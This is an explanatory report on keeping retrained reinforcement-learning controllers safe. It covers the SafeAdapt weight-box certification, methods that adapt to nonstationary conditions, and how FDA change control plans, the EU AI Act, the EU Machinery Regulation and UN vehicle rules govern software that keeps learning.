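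Engineers first supply a function that labels an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state. In Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which a character crosses the ice, the unsafe actions are steps that could end in a hole. The program then lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with that state's safe actions.

Next, the program searches for the largest box around the old weights in which every policy chooses a safe action in every listed state. The box gives each weight its own range, for example from 1.7 to 2.3. It contains far too many policies to test one by one, so the program uses interval bound propagation. It passes the ranges through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower and an upper bound on the score of each action. Suppose a state has one safe action, with a score between 2.2 and 3.8, and one unsafe action, with a score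 between 0.4 and 1.6. In the worst case, the safe action scores 2.2 and the unsafe action 1.6, and the policy still gives the safe action a probability of about 65%.

If a state has m safe actions, their combined probability has to exceed m/(m + 1). With three safe directions and one hole, the threshold is 3/4. The step into the hole then has a probability below 1/4, and at least one safe direction has a probability above 1/4, so the most probable action is safe. A policy can fail this test and still be safe, so the box may be smaller than it needs to be.

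The program then trains on the new task as usual, but after every update it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. If an update takes the weight in the example to 2.5, the program resets it to 2.3.

Anisimov and colleagues prove that every policy produced in this way is safe on the old task, under four conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, each listed state must have a safe action, and the old policy must pass the test. The deployed policy must also always take its most probable action, so the guarantee doesn't cover random exploration during training. The theorem also doesn't cover safety on the new task, and the box may not contain any policy that performs well there.

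The researchers trained policies on one 4 × 4 lake, retrained them on another with the holes in different places, and tested them on both. The table shows the results of ten runs.

| Retraining method | Dangerous squares handled safely, old lake | Runs with a safe route, old lake | Runs reaching the goal, old lake | Runs reaching the goal, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 1 | 0 | 10 |
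| EWC | 94% | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 10 | 9 | 10 |

EWC scores well on the share of dangerous squares, but one wrong step on the usual route is enough to land the agent in a hole. On larger lakes, up to 8 × 8, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old lake and lost a little performance on the new one.

In another grid world, the character collects good apples and must avoid poisoned ones. With SafeAdapt, it again chose a safe action in every dangerous state, compared with 93% of them under the other two methods. SafeAdapt also matched unrestricted training on the new task, but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 because the method preserves only safety.

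These worlds have far fewer states than a robot's. Dividing each of the cheetah's 17 state variables into ten bands would give 10¹⁷ states to check. The labels also cover only one step ahead, so engineers would have to label the whole backward reachable tube as forbidden and update those labels as the hardware wears.

### When someone repeals the old rule

Preserving old behaviour makes sense for the cheetah, because it will regain the use of its leg and its speed limit never changes. Coursey and colleagues define the problem so that the current policy must respect the present task's limits and also those of every earlier task, under that earlier task's conditions. In 2025 they acknowledged that the definition of safety may change for some systems. Preserving the old rule can be a mistake when that happens.

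Suppose a warehouse robot observes only its own position, and its rules allow it to travel north but not south along a certain aisle. SafeAdapt certifies that the robot will never go south there. The managers then reverse the aisle, so that only southward travel is allowed. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but it now guarantees that the robot will never go in the permitted direction. Further training can't correct this, because every policy that goes south there is outside the certified box. EWC would eventually let the robot learn the new direction, but its penalty would slow the learning.

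The conflict disappears if the policy's input also includes which version of the rule applies. In Frozen Lake, for instance, the input includes which of the two lakes the character is on. With this kind of input, the robot could keep both behaviours, which is useful for a seasonal rule that will return.

A stricter rule, by contrast, can make SafeAdapt stop. If the managers close an aisle that the robot has been using, the old policy fails the safety test under the new labels, and SafeAdapt finds no box. Stopping is inconvenient but safer than certifying the policy against the wrong rule. Engineers can train a policy that follows the new rule and then compute a new box.

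Removing a repealed rule from EWC is harder. Coursey and colleagues store a separate set of old weights and importances for each task, so engineers could delete the set from the period when the rule applied. But that set also protects everything else the policy learned then, such as how to keep its balance. Later sets contain traces of the rule too, because the penalty kept the network near its old weights while it learned later tasks.

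Zhou and colleagues describe a more selective system called KnowBody. When it revises its estimate of the robot's body, it suspends the rules that depended on the old estimate until it has rechecked them. Engineers could treat legal constraints the same way if they recorded which law each one came from, although the machine would need a cautious substitute for any suspended constraint while they checked it.

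### When a change is faster than learning

Relearning takes time, and the controller may be unsafe until it finishes. An earlier method, LILAC+, tightened its constraints when it forecast difficult conditions. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes an explicit test for this danger, which compares the size of a forecast change with what the controller has adapted to before.

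One network condenses recent observations into a list of numbers that describes the present conditions, and another forecasts that list ten updates ahead. The distance between the two lists, A, measures the coming change. Engineers also use training records to set C, the largest change they trust the controller to recover from in time. If the ratio ρ = A/C is above 1, the method lowers the highest acceptable risk from its normal value τ₀ to

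$$\tau=\tau_0-k\,(\rho-1),$$

where k controls how strongly it reacts. With A = 3 and C = 2, the ratio is 1.5. If τ₀ is 0.3 and k is 0.2, the acceptable risk drops to 0.2. A shield then replaces any action with a higher predicted risk, and an extra penalty during training makes such actions less attractive.

A weakness of C is that it's calculated only from changes the controller recovered from. If the controller recovered from 5 of 100 changes of size 3, those 5 count towards C and the 95 failures don't. Engineers can compensate by choosing a low value from the list of recoveries, but the list alone doesn't show how low it has to be.

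Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, with ten runs per version. In the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic conditions, violations fell from 6.9% of steps to 4.4%. The shield without the training penalty reached 5.1%, within the margin of error of the full method. In the worst 1,000-step period, the shield alone did better, with violations in 3.35% of steps compared with 5.35% for the full method.

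These figures are weak evidence of how well the car recovers from a change, because traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at *every* step. The 1,000 steps after one change therefore contained about 500 more, so the experiment measures how safely the car drives in constantly changing traffic. Tomashevskiy also doesn't fully report driving performance, so the car may have become safer partly by making less progress.

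The comparison behind the test is still useful, especially when the date of a change is known. If retraining and checking a controller takes six weeks and a new limit takes effect in four, the ratio is 1.5, and the operator knows a month ahead that the machine will need a temporary restriction for two weeks.

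## Approving changes in advance: medical-device and product-safety law

In regulated industries, a manufacturer needs permission to use a retrained controller. A regulator approves a device based on tests of one version. Those tests are weaker evidence about a version with different weights, so the manufacturer normally has to apply again. If a controller retrains every month and each review takes three months, the manufacturer will have produced three newer versions by the time the regulator approves one.

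One solution is to freeze the software at approval. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI-enabled medical devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change. A frozen controller is easier to regulate but can't adapt when its hardware or patients change. Alternatively, the regulator can approve certain changes, and the method of testing them, before the manufacturer makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through predetermined change control plans.

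### The three parts of a plan

The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but not if the change follows a plan that the FDA authorised together with the device. The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts, which the 2024 version explains in detail.

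The first part describes the planned changes. For each one, the manufacturer states what will change, why, and how the device should perform afterwards. It also states how often it expects to make updates, whether software or a person will implement them, and whether they will be the same for every device or differ for some hospitals or patients. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

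The second part, the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer has to keep test data separate from training data and set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a new version fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will inform users, monitor the device after an update and, if applicable, return to an earlier version.

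FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. This prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If each version only had to be within two points of the previous one, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and the alarm would end up detecting 82.5%. The second update would fail the comparison with the original because detection would have fallen to 87%.

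The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, first individually and then together. For example, one update might make an alarm more sensitive and another might let it use a noisier sensor. Each could be acceptable alone, but together they could cause so many false alarms that nurses stop responding.

Although the guidance is not legally binding, a device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" if its manufacturer departs from an authorised plan in a way that could significantly affect safety and doesn't apply for authorisation again. The FDA can then seek to have the device seized.

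### What a plan can cover

Three kinds of change may be suitable for a plan: retraining the software on new data to improve its performance, letting it accept new sources of input, and adapting it to a particular group within the approved patient population. The device must keep its intended use. FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, three of which appear below.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
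|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the agreed margin | A claim that the software can predict a crisis before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

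In the ventilator example, the plan covered the change itself, but the manufacturer had to use a different method of establishing the correct answers. The approval therefore depends on both what the manufacturer changes and how it tests the change. Changing the plan also generally requires a new application.

The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates the device automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates. SafeAdapt's box around a policy's old weights could serve as one such boundary, although the manufacturer would still need evidence of safety under new conditions.

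### A new glucose sensor for an insulin controller

Medtronic's SmartGuard is insulin-pump software that uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the insulin dose every five minutes, aiming for a glucose level of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. It continually adapts to the user's insulin needs, and the FDA cleared this adaptation as part of the software, so it doesn't require a new application each time. SmartGuard's controller may not have been trained, but a trained one would have the same problem with a new sensor.

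If the new sensor reads 20% too high, the true glucose level is only 83 when the controller keeps the reading at 100. A related Medtronic program stops insulin delivery when glucose is low or about to become low. With the same error and a limit of 65, the reading would not reach the limit until the true level was 54, although anything below 70 counts as low. As with the shuttle's worn brakes, the rule is the same but the controller is based on a wrong assumption about the hardware.

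US rules set requirements for each part of the system. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) allows a controller like SmartGuard to take glucose readings only from sensors cleared as integrated continuous glucose monitors, unless the agency accepts another type. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets separate requirements for these sensors.

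The controller's manufacturer must also specify how well a connected sensor has to perform and have a strategy for ensuring it does. The controller must keep treatment safe if the connection fails, and must record its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections. The manufacturers must agree in advance on who will handle complaints and investigate incidents, because otherwise each company could blame the other's device.

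FDA (2025) cleared SmartGuard on 29 August together with a plan for adding sensors and pumps. The plan follows FDA's separate draft guidance for all kinds of medical devices. According to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, FDA intended to finalise that guidance.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, on a later version of SmartGuard, describes how Medtronic can add a new sensor model without a new application. The sensor must first meet minimum specifications for performance and compatibility. Medtronic then runs virtual clinical trials, in which simulated patients use the controller with the new sensor, and compares the results with criteria fixed in advance. If the sensor passes, engineers integrate it with the controller and test the combination. Medtronic can then add the sensor to the product's labelling and inform users.

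The plan also covers sensors that change after Medtronic has approved them for use with SmartGuard. Medtronic evaluates the change and, if necessary, repeats the qualification. The sensor must still meet the minimum specifications and pass the integration tests, but Medtronic repeats the virtual trials only as needed. If the sensor is no longer compatible, Medtronic removes it from the labelling and notifies users. Replacing a used-up sensor with another of the same model is ordinary use and does not require this process.

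### How much a virtual trial can show

Medtronic had already used simulation to support a second sensor. In its clinical study, 212 people with type 1 diabetes completed about four months with the Simplera Sync sensor. Medtronic then relied on a simulation of 88 days of use for the Guardian 4. Depending on the settings, the virtual patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for an average of 76% to 82% of the time, and below 70 for 1% to 2.3%. In the last stage of the clinical study, adults were within that range 80% of the time and children 71%, and both groups were below it less than 2% of the time. Medtronic concluded that the two sensors should be clinically equivalent.

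Medtronic also compared its virtual patients with real ones and found equivalent results. But a simulation can reveal only the sensor errors that its designers included. For instance, some glucose sensors read too low when the wearer lies on them, which can make a controller withhold insulin that the person needs. A virtual trial won't detect this problem if its sensor model omits the error. Monitoring real users after the change is therefore important, especially if the new sensor works differently from those used to build the simulation.

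Medtronic wanted to extend the later version of SmartGuard to adults with type 2 diabetes and to two more insulins, Lyumjev and Fiasp. The plan did not include these changes, so the company filed a new application. It didn't have to run another clinical study, because the FDA had already approved the same software for these uses as part of a complete pump system. Medtronic extended the plan at the same time, adding tests for the new patients and insulins.

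### Too slow or too loose?

In August, FDA (2026) opened a consultation on devices that use generative AI. In response, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. The comment concerns generative AI rather than change control plans, but the same delay arises when a plan doesn't cover a useful fix, because the manufacturer has to wait for a new authorisation while patients use the old version.

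Preparing a plan can also delay the original product, because the manufacturer must predict future changes and design tests for them. An article on JD Supra, a website that publishes articles by law firms, analyzes the 2024 draft guidance and advises manufacturers to weigh the benefits of a plan against launching without one and applying for changes later. A plan is probably most worthwhile for changes the manufacturer expects to repeat, such as adding sensors, because it can reuse the tests.

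The opposite risk is that the regulator approves a plan so vague that the manufacturer can justify almost any update. "Retrain to improve accuracy" is too vague because accuracy could rise on average while falling for children. The FDA reduces this risk by demanding specific changes, relevant patient groups and fixed criteria. If the FDA can't resolve its objections to a plan, it can authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. But it does not intend to reassess the adequacy of changes made under a plan when the manufacturer later applies for something else, so a weak test in an authorised plan could let through several poor updates.

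Outsiders can't easily judge how strict a plan is. The public summary of SmartGuard's plan lists the tests but gives no numerical acceptance criteria for a new sensor. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of each plan's tests and performance requirements, but companies can withhold trade secrets.

SmartGuard shows that manufacturers use and revise these plans. FDA has since issued another clearance that includes a plan. But clearances don't show how many sensors Medtronic has added or rejected, or how patients fared afterwards. To judge whether advance approval works, researchers would need the number of updates released, rejected and withdrawn under each plan, and the number of incidents with each version. Regulators elsewhere may soon provide more cases. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators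 has finalised principles for such plans.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to many other products. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change, made after the system enters the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

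Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. For example, a company that sells a learned controller as a safety component in an electricity grid could document that the controller will retrain monthly on new demand data, within fixed voltage limits and subject to certain tests. Those monthly updates would not need a new assessment. Using the controller to manage gas valves as well would require a new assessment because it would change the controller's purpose.

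The AI Act differs from the American system mainly in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a medical device manufacturer's plan before authorising it. Under the Act, the provider of the grid controller carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve its description of future changes. A market surveillance authority can examine the documentation later, but by then the controller may have been in use for years. The Act requires outside assessors for some other systems.

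These obligations do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the amended dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as the grid controller, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it. This gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to old systems, even changes that would make them safer.

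### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is stricter about learning that affects safety. It requires an independent body to take part in the conformity assessment when a machine learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near.

The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A warehouse robot could therefore learn faster routes, but it could not learn to come closer to people than the assessed minimum distance. This resembles a policy that learns behind a fixed safety filter, though the filter must still suit the hardware as it wears.

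The regulation also requires the machine to keep a five-year record of safety software versions installed after it goes on sale. Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. After an accident, investigators can use these records to determine which version was running, which was unclear in several of Waymo's school-bus incidents.

A substantial modification under this regulation is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. A factory that retrains a robot's safety system could become responsible for assessing it.

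### Vehicles and aircraft

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. Before each update, it must determine and record whether the new software affects any function that the authorities have approved. For example, an update to the steering assistance may affect such a function, but an update to the music player usually doesn't.

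The regulation uses an identification number, the RXSWIN, to link approved functions to software versions. The X stands for the relevant UN regulation, so R79SWIN identifies software covered by Regulation 79 on steering. If a change to that software requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must give the software a new number. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software behind each number, which lets an inspector check whether a car has the approved version. Tracking versions this way would be difficult if a controller learned separately in every car, because the fleet could soon contain thousands of versions.

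Regulation 156 also requires that a vehicle restore the previous software version or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. But the regulation is mainly about managing updates, and does not require manufacturers to look for situations in which the existing software has become unsuitable.

Newer UN rules on automated driving come closer to doing so. They combine approval of the vehicle with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and they require the manufacturer to monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo could install its school-bus update before it filed the recall.

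Aviation regulators do not yet have a general way to approve controllers that learn in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that stay fixed after approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in operation and need different methods of assurance. No aircraft changes its own software between approvals, but the manufacturer can collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version as a design change.

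### Noticing that something else has changed

All these rules require some form of reassessment when the product changes. They are less consistent about what must happen when the law or the product's surroundings change but the product does not. For example, a lower speed limit is not a substantial modification under the AI Act, and it creates no update to record under Regulation 156.

The table compares the two duties.

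| Rules | Reassessment after a product change | Duty to notice outside changes |
|---|---|---|
| FDA plans | New application for significant changes outside the plan | Monitoring depends on the device and plan; SmartGuard's plan covers changes to connected sensors and pumps |
| EU AI Act | New assessment after a substantial modification | Providers must monitor whether high-risk systems still meet the Act's requirements |
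| EU Machinery Regulation | New assessment after a substantial modification | Limited duties to test samples and investigate complaints |
| UN Regulation 156 | New or extended approval when an update requires it | None of a general kind |
| UN rules on automated driving | Approval of relevant changes | Monitoring in service, and compliance with local traffic rules |
| Aviation rules | Approval of design changes | Manufacturers must investigate failures; regulators can order changes |

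Monitoring detects changes in a system's surroundings better than changes in the law. The AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. If a grid controller's forecasts become less accurate because many homes have installed batteries, the data should show it. FDA similarly suggests that a plan could call for retraining when the incoming data shifts. But a lower legal limit may leave every performance figure unchanged, as it did for the shuttle.

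Rules that require continuing compliance with current law do cover such amendments. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires the active system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of travelling "safely and legally". Under either standard, a new traffic law can make an unchanged car non-compliant. The manufacturer therefore has to keep up with the law, but it depends on services such as Britain's digital traffic orders to get new rules in a usable form.

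Authorities can also order changes to equipment already in use. Aviation regulators do this with airworthiness directives, which tell operators what to inspect or modify and by when. The German ordinance on solar inverters did the same for the 50.2 Hz rule. This approach relies on the authority, rather than each manufacturer, to notice the problem.

A change control plan could cover both duties if it also included outside events. For the shuttle, the manufacturer could list a lower speed limit as a trigger and specify a temporary speed cap in the safety filter and the tests a retrained policy must pass. The regulator would review the plan in advance. If the limit dropped, the operator could apply the cap immediately and install the retrained policy once it passed the tests.
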